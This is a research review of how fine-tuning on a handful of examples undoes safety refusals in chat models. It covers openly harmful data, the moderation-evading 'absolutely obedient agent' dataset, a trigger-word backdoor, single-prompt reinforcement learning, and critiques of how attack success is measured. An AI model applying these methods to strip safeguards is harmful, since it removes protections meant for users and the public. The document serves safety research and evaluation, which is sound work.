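# Why Fine-Tuning on a Few Examples Can Undo Safety Refusals: The Role of Dataset Structure

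## Refusals, fine-tuning and how a loss of safety is measured

A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests in conversation and to decline some of them. If someone asks for help with a fraud, for example, it usually gives a stock reply such as "I can't help with that". Such a reply is a refusal, and the model as its developer releases it, refusals included, is the aligned model. Many developers also let customers train the released model further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that as few as ten examples could make two leading models of the day answer harmful requests that they had refused before. Some of the datasets with this effect contain nothing openly harmful, so it is not obvious whether the damage comes from the meaning of the examples or from how they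 are ordered, repeated, worded and formatted.

### Where refusals come from

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This training does not reward the model for being helpful or harmless. Two further rounds usually follow. In instruction tuning, the model learns from requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The result is often what *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls a "refusal mechanism", by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

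Some companies put separate filters around their models, but a refusal by the model itself is ordinary output. It comes from the same weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that produce all the model's other answers. The model refuses because, after a harmful request, those weights make "I can't" a more likely opening than "Sure". Any training that changes the weights can change that likelihood too.

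### A training example and its loss

A fine-tuning example usually has three parts: a system prompt, which is a standing instruction from whoever runs the model; a user's request; and the answer the model should learn to give. The system prompt might be "You are a helpful assistant", the request might ask how to keep basil alive indoors, and the answer might be two sentences on light and water.

Call these parts $s_i$, $u_i$ and $a_i$ for example number $i$, and let $\theta$ stand for the weights. Supervised fine-tuning on $m$ examples looks for weights that make this quantity, the loss, small:

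$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i; \theta)$$

Here $p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i; \theta)$ is the probability that the model would produce exactly the answer $a_i$ after the system prompt $s_i$ and request $u_i$. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per token. The sum includes only the answer's tokens because the model is learning to reply to the request, not to write it.

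A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9. The model therefore has little to learn from an answer close to what it would have written anyway, but a helpful answer to a request it would have refused starts with tokens that add much more to the loss. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the term "discrepancy" for the gap between the training answer and the aligned model's own behaviour on the same input. One way they measure it is by counting how often the aligned model refuses the training inputs.

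### Updates, batches and epochs

Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. An update moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Usually the gradient comes from only some of the examples, a batch, and the number of examples in it is the batch size $B$. In its simplest form the update is

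$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $\ell_i$ is example $i$'s share of the loss, $\nabla \ell_i$ is its gradient and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. (Most current software uses a refinement such as AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight using a running record of earlier gradients.) One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

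The number of updates is then the number of examples divided by the batch size, times the number of epochs. Ten epochs on ten examples therefore take 10 updates at batch size 10, but 100 at batch size 1. Qi and colleagues used a batch size of 10 on Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open chat model from Meta with seven billion weights, so five epochs on ten examples took five updates. Each update used all ten examples together, so their order could have little effect. *Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) used a batch size of 1. For comparison, one epoch on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions and answers, takes roughly 400 updates at the batch size of 128 in Meta's official recipe.

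Full fine-tuning can change any of a model's weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a table of weights $W$, it learns two thin tables $U$ and $V$, and the model then uses $W + UV$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 needs only 65,536. LoRA is popular because it takes fewer computing resources, but it cannot express every change that full fine-tuning can. Qi and colleagues report mainly full fine-tuning, while Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used LoRA, so a result from one study may not hold under the other's method.

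### Counting harmful answers

To find out whether a model has lost its refusals, researchers send it harmful requests that were not in the training data and count the ones it answers. With $N$ requests, the attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c(\text{request}_j, \text{reply}_j)$$

where $c$ is 1 if the reply counts as harmful and 0 if not. Nearly all the trouble is in $c$, though the requests deserve a look as well.

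AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues, is the most common source of harmful test instructions. The set in circulation has 520, on themes such as cybercrime, discrimination and dangerous advice. It is repetitive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, so a model that starts complying on that one subject raises its compliance rate by almost five percentage points. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench to be broader, with 510 behaviours, 400 of them text-only. Qi and colleagues wrote a test set, now known as HEx-PHI, based on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. It has 30 instructions for each of eleven prohibited categories, 330 in total. SORRY-Bench has 440 instructions in 44 categories.

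The simplest way to score a reply is phrase matching. A program searches the reply for stock expressions of refusal ("I'm sorry", "As an" and dozens more) and records a successful attack if it finds none. This method can count harmless replies as harmful and harmful replies as refusals. Qi and colleagues show a model that was asked to promote a "secret" betting strategy and instead wrote a post about responsible gambling, which counted as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase. Another reply gave working instructions for attacking a website but counted as a refusal because it ended by noting that such attacks are "illegal". Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens a model may write can shift an attack success rate (ASR) measured this way by up to 30%.

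The worst recorded case of phrase matching overstating an attack's success is in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which tested harmful requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching, but 2.7% when a language model graded the replies for specific and convincing content. Of the 50 final replies the researchers read from one of the three models, 31 only translated the request back into English.

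The alternative is to have a second model, called a judge, read the request and the reply and give a score. Qi and colleagues use GPT-4 as the judge and give it the relevant usage policy and a scale from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it does what the user wanted, without deviation). They report the mean score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of replies that score 5. Judges are better than phrase matching but can still be biased. Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overrated the replies by 0.48 on average and the 2023 GPT-4 judge by 0.21, while a classifier that Mazeika and colleagues had trained for HarmBench came within about 0.01. Those replies answered requests that used prompting tricks, and only one of the four models that wrote them had been trained further to remove its safeguards,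 so the exact errors may not carry over to fine-tuned models in general. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six newer judges on another human-labelled set, and the best of them agreed with people on 92.3% of replies.

Phrase matching and the GPT-4 judge can be compared directly on fine-tuned models. After Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 openly harmful examples, phrase matching gave 90.9% and the judge gave 91.8%. After one epoch on Alpaca, the figures were 44.6% and 31.8%. The methods agree when a model has lost nearly all its refusals but differ when the loss is partial, as it usually is with ordinary data.

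Much of the disagreement concerns replies that are willing but empty, as when a model answers a harmful request with "Here is how to do it" and then stops or rambles. Such a reply is evidence that the model has lost the habit of refusing, but very little evidence that it has become dangerous. Souly and colleagues wanted their score to reflect danger, so it is zero for a refusal and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the reply is. Xie and colleagues rewrote the 2023 judge's instructions so that willing but empty replies score 3 instead of 5, and their ASR counts only scores above 3.

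| Study | Test requests | A reply counts when | Willing but empty reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | HEx-PHI | GPT-4 scores it 5 out of 5 | Can count |
| Xie and colleagues | AdvBench | GPT-4.1-mini scores it above 3 out of 5 | Does not count |
| Wang and colleagues | AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench | It contains no refusal phrase | Counts |
| Fraser and colleagues | SORRY-Bench | A trained classifier labels the request as fulfilled | Should not count |

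Wang and colleagues also report a judge score from 1 to 5, which partly makes up for their loose ASR measure. Xie and colleagues checked their judge against five human raters on 100 replies and report 92% accuracy, with false positives at 12% and false negatives at 14%. Those numbers cannot all be right under the usual definitions, since error rates of 12% and 14% put accuracy between 86% and 88%. The judge is probably still accurate enough to distinguish 90% from 10%, but it would be a poor basis for claims about a five-point difference.

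Chance also limits how precisely a loss of safety can be measured. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model on the same data five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a training run. After four epochs, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Replies to the same request also vary unless the researcher sets the temperature (the amount of chance in picking each token) to zero, as Qi and colleagues did. A model that refuses a request once may therefore answer it on another try. Nguyen and colleagues asked an unmodified Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times at an ordinary temperature. Every request drew at least one reply without a refusal phrase, and the stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

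### Content and structure

A dataset's content is what its examples convey, however they are arranged. Its structure covers the order and grouping of the examples, repetition, similarity among the answers, format, and the position of particular words in the prompts. For example, two files could contain the same ten harmless question-answer pairs, five about houseplants and five about train travel. If one file puts all the plant questions first and the other alternates between the two subjects, the files have the same content but different structure.

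Giving all five plant questions in the first file the same answer, "Water it once a week," also changes the file's structure, because one repeated answer replaces five different ones. But it changes the content too. The advice about light and soil is gone, and some of the questions now have a wrong answer.

Reordering the examples does not change the loss $L(\theta)$, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so any effect of order must come from the path that the updates take. Repeating an answer replaces terms of the sum, which changes the training target. Order is therefore the only part of structure that an experimenter can change while holding content fixed. Tests of repetition, wording and format nearly always change both structure and content.

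Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from two public instruction sets, Alpaca and Dolly, but had the model write its own answers and then trained it on them. It became much less harmful than the same model trained on the original answers, which is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning by itself weakens refusals. But the swap changed facts, style and layout all at once, so Fraser and colleagues attribute the damage to the "content and/or format" of the data.

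### Three kinds of training data

Openly harmful datasets pair harmful requests with answers that comply. Fine-tuning on them weakens refusals because it trains the forbidden behaviour directly. This alone does not explain why so few examples are enough, or why the model also starts complying with harmful requests on other subjects.

Other data only suggest obedience. The standard example is the obedient-agent dataset of Qi and colleagues (called AOA in the papers, for "absolutely obedient agent"), which has ten examples, none of which asks for anything dangerous. In five, the response states that the model will follow any instruction. In the other five, the response begins with the same eager opening and then carries out a harmless task, such as explaining gravity. Qi and colleagues tried several moderation tools on the dataset in 2023, and none flagged any of the examples. Xie and colleagues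 found that a later model detected the intent when given instructions written for fine-tuning data.

Finally, ordinary data are examples like those in Alpaca and Dolly, which people use to make models more useful. "Ordinary" describes the text, whatever the purpose of the person who assembled it. Xie and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, for example, each built datasets of harmless requests and answers to weaken refusals. Wang and colleagues also report that content moderation flags some examples in the public, supposedly benign datasets used in earlier studies.

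Wang and colleagues object to sorting data by harmfulness alone. A harmless request can be worded so that an aligned model refuses it. Fine-tuning on that request paired with a helpful answer trains the model to replace a refusal with compliance, just as openly harmful data would. They argue that the danger depends on the change in behaviour that an example trains, and on whether that change spreads beyond the training inputs to harmful requests, which they call transfer.

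## How few examples are enough

Evidence that a handful of examples can change a model's answers to harmful requests in general goes back to October 2023. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They controlled the whole procedure for Llama, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was available only through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, where they could only upload data and choose the number of epochs. They tried openly harmful data, the obedient-agent dataset and ordinary data, and tested each resulting model on their 330 harmful instructions.

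### Ten openly harmful examples

For the harmful data, the researchers drew 10, 50 or 100 requests with their replies from a collection published by the AI company Anthropic. They checked by hand that each example was harmful and kept them all out of the test set. Each example also had a system prompt telling the model to be helpful and always carry out the user's instructions. They used the same prompt in testing, but it had very little effect by itself. With it, the original GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 1.8%, and the original Llama 0.3%.

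Five epochs on ten examples raised those rates to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0% for Llama. A hundred examples raised them to 91.8% and 80.0%, and fifty had about the same effect as a hundred. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples therefore cost less than 20 cents and had nearly the same effect as using a hundred, while Llama needed somewhere between ten and fifty examples to get close to its hundred-example rate.

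Ten examples could hardly cover all eleven categories in the test set, so a rate of 88.8% means the change spread well beyond the subjects in the training data. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. That is a reasonable guess, but they inferred it from the models' answers and did not examine the models' internals. The way the ten training answers begin also helps to explain the result, and more simply. All of them start by complying where the aligned model would probably have refused, so they all train the model toward the same kind of first few tokens, however much their subjects differ.

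### Later models

Small harmful datasets still undo refusals in many models newer than Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though developers have had three years to make refusals sturdier. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six open models on sets of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 harmful pairs, with three runs at each size. They used LoRA for three epochs and took the training and test requests from different collections. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was fluent and contained a stock refusal phrase in its first 400 characters. Before fine-tuning, the six models refused between 91% and 100% of the AdvBench requests. The table shows how many pairs it took to bring that down to 20% or less.

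| Model | Smallest set that worked in all three runs | Smaller sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | None tried |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5 | None tried |
| OLMo-2-13B | 10 | 5 worked in one run |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 10 worked in two runs |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 5 and 10 failed |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 5 and 10 failed |

Five examples were enough to undo refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, but ten were too few for Tulu-3-8B. Both started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their later training, so how a developer trains a model after pretraining seems to affect how many examples are needed. Model size is a poor predictor, since the larger OLMo model lost its refusals with fewer examples than the smaller one.

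The OLMo-2-13B result is not robust, though. In a separate set of runs on that model, Lee and colleagues failed to remove its refusals with either five or ten examples. Their runs differ in the harmful pairs used, the starting values of the LoRA correction and the order of the batches. With so little data, any of these could change the result, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

It also counts refusals, and a reply that doesn't refuse isn't always harmful. Across all the experiments, about one reply in ten contained no stock refusal but was still safe according to Llama-Guard, a classifier made by Meta. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the difference hardly matters, because Llama-Guard rated 84% to 98% of the replies unsafe.

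Two other groups got similar results with small datasets. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found that fine-tuning on ten synthetic harmful examples made Llama-3.1-8B much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, fine-tuned Llama 3 models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They estimated how dangerous each model was by multiplying its accuracy on a hazardous biology test by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. Fine-tuning raised this product more in larger models, which have more knowledge. The same small dataset can therefore do more harm as models improve, even if it is no better at removing refusals.

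For hosted models, there is better evidence that fine-tuning can undo refusals than of how little data it takes. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on openly harmful pairs, and the attack success rate (the share of replies scoring above 3 out of 5) was between 95.0% and 98.9% on every one, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But they were comparing kinds of data and did not look for the smallest set that would work. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used harmless requests to substantially lower the safety scores of 16 models, including some hosted Gemini and GPT models. A thousand examples is a small dataset by most standards, but it is a hundred times larger than ten examples. Neither study covers the leading hosted models of late 2026.

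Reinforcement learning can work with even less data, because it needs no example answers. The model writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich, Cai and colleagues used it to remove the refusals of fifteen open models, with 7 to 20 billion weights, by training each on a single harmful prompt. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to find out what a determined attacker could do with it. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), rewarding compliance with unsafe prompts brought the model's refusal rate close to zero while its scores on other benchmarks held up.

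### Ten examples of obedience

The obedient-agent dataset is more puzzling because it contains only five declarations of obedience and five harmless tasks whose answers open eagerly. Qi and colleagues also used a system prompt in every example to rename the model and order it to be absolutely obedient.

| Harmfulness rate | Before | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
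| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same ten examples were almost harmless after three epochs and devastating after ten. "Ten examples are enough" is therefore an incomplete claim unless it also says how many times the model went through them. (Llama's slight fall at the end amounts to 13 of the 330 test requests. Fraser and colleagues saw larger differences between runs that differed only in their random seed, so it probably means little.)

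After five epochs, ten openly harmful examples did much more damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo than the ten obedient ones (88.8% against 49.1%), but the reverse was true for Llama (50.0% against 72.1%). The two kinds of data were tested differently, so the Llama result doesn't establish that training on obedience is more damaging than training on harmful answers. In the obedient-agent tests, every harmful request came with the obedience system prompt used in training. Each request also began with the phrase that had introduced the harmless training tasks, which included the model's new name and a command to execute an instruction.

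Qi and colleagues kept the system prompt the same so they could rule it out as the sole cause of the result. The original models received it too and still had a harmfulness rate of 0%. But they did not establish how the fine-tuned model behaves without these cues. It may have lost its refusals altogether, or it may have learned only to open with "Of course" and go on to answer when a message begins with this phrase under this system prompt. In the second case, someone who sent the same harmful request in ordinary words might still get a refusal.

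The difference matters a great deal for working out what the model learned from the ten examples, though an attacker would not care much about it, since whoever fine-tunes the model can also supply the phrase. Researchers could check this by testing the same fine-tuned model with and without the system prompt, and with and without the opening phrase.

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues shows that the narrower kind of learning is possible. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, whose requests all ended with the same few nonsense words, and 100 refusals of requests without those words. The resulting model's harmfulness rate was 63.3% when the words were present but only 4.2% when they were absent. The model learned this contrast from explicit examples of refusal. The obedient-agent dataset contains none, so its effect may well reach further beyond the cue, though the published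 rates are not enough to determine how far.

### Few examples, few updates and small changes

"A few examples" can suggest that the dataset is small, that training is short, or that the weights hardly move, but these need not go together. Qi and colleagues' runs on Llama-2-7b-Chat are useful for separating them because the batch sizes are known and all the results use the same measure.

| Training data | Examples | Epochs | Updates | Harmfulness rate |
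|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50.0% |
| Openly harmful | 50 | 5 | 25 | 80.3% |
| Openly harmful | 100 | 5 | 50 | 80.0% |
| Obedient-agent | 10 | 3 | 3 | 54.2% |
| Obedient-agent | 10 | 5 | 5 | 72.1% |
| Obedient-agent | 10 | 10 | 10 | 68.2% |
| Alpaca | About 52,000 | 1 | About 400 | 16.1% |

Between the first two rows, the number of examples and the number of updates both grow fivefold, so the rise from 50.0% to 80.3% could come from the greater variety of the data or simply from more training. Finding out which would require training on the ten examples for 25 updates. The counts from Lee and colleagues have the same problem. At their batch size of 4, three epochs take about six updates for five examples but 75 for a hundred. So when ten examples fail to remove a model's refusals and 25 succeed, the cause may be the extra examples or just the extra updates.

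OpenAI's service chose the batch size for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the number of updates can't be calculated from the number of epochs alone. The well-known figure of five updates applies only to Llama, which had a harmfulness rate of 50.0%, compared with 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

More updates do not always weaken refusals further. When Qi and colleagues varied the number of epochs on 100 harmful examples, the result hardly changed. The single-prompt experiments use the smallest possible dataset but train on it repeatedly. Microsoft (2026) describes the method as a loop in which the model writes several replies to the prompt, a judge scores them, and the scores are used to update the model. One prompt can therefore supply many different training replies.

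A large dataset and a long run are not enough to remove most refusals. One epoch on Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These increases are worrying for ordinary data, but they are far smaller than those caused by ten harmful or obedient examples. Long runs on harmless data also don't always do noticeable damage. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data, most of them for 200 updates on 1,600 examples. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the models, and by less or not at all in the other 54.

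The remaining factor is the size of the weight change. Qi and colleagues trained with AdamW, which usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate in one update. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a rough upper limit on how much any weight can change. The Alpaca run had about 80 times as many updates as five epochs on ten examples, at two-fifths of the learning rate, so its limit was about 32 times as high, yet it did much less damage. However, its weights may have moved less than the limit allows, because many of the updates may have cancelled one another out.

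Lee and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on 100 harmful examples in three ways, one with the ordinary loss and two with modified training procedures. The ordinary run changed the weights by about 0.61 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes, averaged over the parts of the model they trained), and the other two changed them by only about 0.23. All three runs ended with a refusal rate between 0% and 6%. A change little more than a third as large was about as effective, so the direction of the change must matter as well as its size.

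Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when it leaves the original weights unchanged. Besides LoRA, Asif and Amiri used representation fine-tuning, which freezes the whole model and learns small edits to the numbers that pass between its layers. Ten harmful examples weakened refusals with this method too.

The size of the change may still matter when the data stay the same. On Alpaca, Qi and colleagues generally found more harm with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, and they suggest this is because the updates are larger and less stable. But smaller batches also mean more updates per epoch, with about 3,250 at batch size 16, eight times as many as at 128, so the batch-size results do not isolate the size of the change either.

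### The identity explanation

To get this effect from ten examples with no harmful requests, Qi and colleagues built the obedient-agent dataset around two tricks that people already used in prompts. One is role-play, in which the user asks the model to play a character that ignores the rules. The other is to make the reply start with words of agreement. Each token depends on those before it, so a reply that begins with "Of course" is more likely to continue by complying.

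In their explanation, fine-tuning both gives the model the new identity of an agent whose first duty is to obey and trains it to begin its answers with agreement. The model then answers harmful requests as that agent would.

This account fits the finding that a system prompt telling the original models they were obedient agents did not make them behave that way, whereas training on ten examples did. The finding would also fit if the models had learned only the opening and nothing about who they were. The reported runs always used all ten examples together, so they cannot show whether the effect came from the five declarations of obedience, the five harmless tasks or the combination. Training on each half alone for the same number of updates would help. Dataset size does not favour either reading, and a few examples can also have the opposite effect, since mixing in ten examples of refusal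 cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 87.3% to 13.0%.

The two parts of the explanation also lead to different predictions. If the effect comes from the new identity, it should depend on what the declarations say, so five differently worded promises of obedience should work about as well as five that share most of their sentences. If it comes from the opening instead, the repeated wording matters, and that wording is part of the dataset's structure as well as its content.

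The ten examples declare the same identity and contain the same openings in any order, so rearranging them should make little difference whether the attack works through the identity or the openings. Xie and colleagues report that shuffling the examples cut the attack success rate on Llama-2-7b-Chat from 78% to 8% in the worst case, and they therefore doubt the identity explanation.

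## Shuffling, rewriting and repeating the ten examples

Xie and colleagues came to the obedient-agent dataset while looking for an attack that moderation tools would miss. After the shuffled examples did so badly on Llama-2-7b-Chat, they made three more versions of the dataset to find out why. In a paper they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, they argue that the attack works because the first few answers are so alike, not because the model takes on a new identity.

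They tested the versions on AdvBench Subset, a selection of 50 requests from AdvBench. As in their other tests, a reply had to score above 3 out of 5 to count as a success, so a reply that promised to help but then gave nothing useful counted as a failure.

| Version | First five examples | Last five examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Declarations of obedience | Harmless tasks | 78% |
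| Shuffled | Usually a mixture | Usually a mixture | 8% in the worst case |
| Reworded | New declarations, more varied in wording | Original tasks | Fell "dramatically" |
| All tasks | New harmless tasks | Original tasks | Fell "dramatically" |
| Repeated | Original questions, all with the same declaration as the answer | Original tasks | Rose |

Xie and colleagues put numbers on the first two results in their text and describe the other three in words.

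### The original ten

In each of the first five examples, the user greets the model by its new name and asks what it can do or whether it would ever judge, change or refuse an instruction. The answers are 58 to 77 words long and nearly interchangeable. Only three are different, since the second and third are identical, as are the fourth and fifth. All five include the words "fulfilling your instructions is my first priority".

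The other five examples are requests for an explanation of gravity, a joke about cats, tips for writing a short story, a pasta recipe and a way to make soap. The subjects vary, but every answer opens with the same 16 words: an agreement, the model's new name and a statement that it is carrying out the instruction. This opening makes up between a quarter and a half of each answer. These examples are therefore quite repetitive too, which matters for any explanation based on similarity.

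With the examples in this order, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 39 of the 50 test requests.

It is not clear how closely this run matches the experiment by Qi and colleagues. Xie and colleagues say they used the same setting but report a batch size of 1, not 10. They also print the ten requests and answers without the obedience system prompt, which is part of the format elsewhere, for example in *Safety at One Shot* (2026). They may have used the prompt without printing it. If they left it out, their models had one fewer cue to connect the training examples with the harmful test requests, and their results would be weaker evidence about the original attack.

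### The same examples in another order

Xie and colleagues shuffled the order of the examples without changing their wording. In the worst case, the number of successful requests fell from 39 to 4 out of 50. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, far too small to explain this 70-point drop.

They had expected little change because shuffling doesn't alter the dataset's meaning. They concluded that the identity explanation "could be incomplete or even incorrect".

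A random shuffle almost always breaks up the block of declarations. There are 252 ways to distribute five declarations and five tasks over ten places, and only one puts all the declarations first. In 200 of the 252, the first five places hold two or three declarations. Xie and colleagues saw breaking up the block as the important difference, because training no longer starts with a run of near-identical answers.

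But a shuffle also changes which examples come last. In the original order, each pass through the data ends with five tasks, in which the model agrees to an instruction and then carries it out. These are the examples closest to answering a harmful request. If a pass ends with declarations instead, the model might respond to a harmful request by declaring its obedience and stopping there. Such a reply would score no more than 3, so the attack success rate could fall even though the model had not gone back to refusing.

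Putting the five tasks first and the five declarations last would help separate these possibilities, because the model would finish on declarations while each half remained an unbroken block of similar answers. Xie and colleagues do not report such a run.

### Five reworded declarations

Next, Xie and colleagues replaced the old declarations with five new ones, which GPT-4o wrote with varied sentence structures, and left the five tasks unchanged. The attack success rate fell dramatically.

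This is probably their best evidence against the identity explanation. If that explanation were right, the new set should work about as well as the old one, because the new declarations describe the same obedient agent and are, if anything, blunter. One describes an agent "without ethical constraints", and in another the agent promises to comply after the user raises the possibility of breaking rules.

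The new set differs in the length of its answers and in its questions, as well as in the variety of its sentences. Its answers are 25 to 37 words long, so they give the model less than half as much text about obedience (about 150 words in total, compared with about 340). All five of the original questions address the model by its new name, but only one of the replacements does. In their tests, Qi and colleagues also began each harmful request with that name. If Xie and colleagues did the same, the rewording may have weakened the model's association between the name and obedience, which could lower the success rate whether or not the answers resembled one another.

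A better test would keep the original questions, match the length of the answers and use several independent sets of paraphrases. With only one set, it is hard to tell whether variety weakened the attack or GPT-4o happened to write five less effective declarations.

### Ten tasks and no declarations

Xie and colleagues also replaced the declarations with five other harmless tasks, such as giving tips on time management or listing the qualities of a good leader. The original tasks stayed in the last five places. All ten examples now showed the model carrying out an instruction, and the attack success rate again fell sharply.

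They count this version as one that reduces similarity among the first five answers. That is debatable, because the new answers all start with the same 16 words as the original tasks, and all five are numbered lists of advice. Three are about writing. One of these, on short stories, is an exact copy of an example already in the dataset, so the model is trained on nine different examples, one of them twice.

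The new first five answers have more similar openings than the declarations they replaced, one of which has a different first sentence from the other four. But the declarations are more alike overall, because they repeat entire sentences and two pairs are identical. The result therefore supports the similarity explanation only if similarity refers to the whole answer. Xie and colleagues do not measure the similarity of the answers in any of these five versions, although they do measure it numerically for other datasets later in the paper.

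The identity explanation can also account for this result. The new examples still describe the model as an obedient agent, but they leave out the long statements about having no principles or opinions of its own. If those statements caused the change in the model's behaviour, removing them should weaken the attack.

The result is more useful as a test of a different idea, that the eager opening alone is enough for the attack to succeed. All ten examples here train the model to use that opening, twice as many as in the original, but the attack did much worse. This suggests that the opening is not enough for Llama-2-7b-Chat, and that the declarations contribute something that five extra tasks do not.

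### More repetition

Xie and colleagues describe the last version in two incompatible ways. They write in the text that they copied the answer from the first declaration into the other four, but their chart caption describes a version that "extends the original dataset to twice". Whichever description is correct, the attack success rate went up, though it started at 39 successes out of 50 and so could rise by no more than 11.

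The text is probably right, since it is more specific and fits the paper's later argument. Copying one answer reduces the number of different declarations from three to one without changing the number of examples or updates. If the similarity explanation is correct, the success rate should be higher.

The copied answer is also the strongest statement of the new identity, and the only one of the original five in which the model denies being ChatGPT or an AI language model. Copying it four times increases the number of examples with this denial from one to five, so the identity explanation also predicts a higher success rate. Copying the fourth answer instead would have made the declarations equally uniform without adding denials.

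If the caption is right, the result has little to do with similarity. Including every example twice doubles the number of updates in each epoch without making the original declarations more alike. More training on the same ten examples can by itself increase the damage, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo in tests by Qi and colleagues.

### Similar first answers or a new identity

Xie and colleagues propose that the attack works better the more alike the first five answers are. All five results go in the direction they would expect, if one accepts their judgement that the new tasks are less alike than the declarations. Their proposal explains the effect of shuffling, which the identity explanation does not obviously do.

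But it combines a claim about similarity with a claim about position, and the two are not equally well supported. Three of the versions change the wording of the first five examples and leave the last five alone, so they cannot show that the first five places are special. Making the last five answers more or less alike might have had the same effect. The claim about position depends entirely on the shuffled version, which changes the order of the ten answers but not their overall similarity.

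Two of the results fit either explanation, so they don't count against a new identity. The all-tasks version removes most of the identity, and the repeated version, if the text describes it correctly, includes it more often. Only the shuffled and reworded versions can help decide between the explanations, and the reworded version also changed the questions and halved the length of the answers.

The explanations are also compatible. A model might learn its new identity more thoroughly from five near-identical statements than from five varied ones. Similarity would then affect how well the model learns the identity, and the identity would still be part of why it stops refusing. The five versions can't rule this out, because none of them repeats an answer unrelated to obedience.

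Xie and colleagues later developed a method that does something like this. They first train a model to give one identical refusal to ten harmless questions, then train it on ordinary answers. The method is effective, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that it substantially weakened refusals in small models. Identical answers can therefore help remove refusals without declaring obedience, but they may not play the same role in the obedient-agent dataset, where the repeated answers promise compliance and all ten examples belong to a single round of training.

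### The worst shuffle and the ten-model comparison

The "worst case" of 8% is worst for the attacker, meaning it is the lowest success rate that Xie and colleagues saw after shuffling. They do not state how many shuffles they tried or what the other results were.

The more runs there are, the lower the worst result tends to be. Suppose that fine-tuning on these ten examples gave a success rate anywhere between 0% and 100% with equal probability, whatever their order. The worst of ten runs would then average about 9%, and a single run at 78% would be unremarkable. Real results probably vary less than that, but if they vary at all, comparing the worst of several shuffles with one figure for the original order will exaggerate the effect of shuffling.

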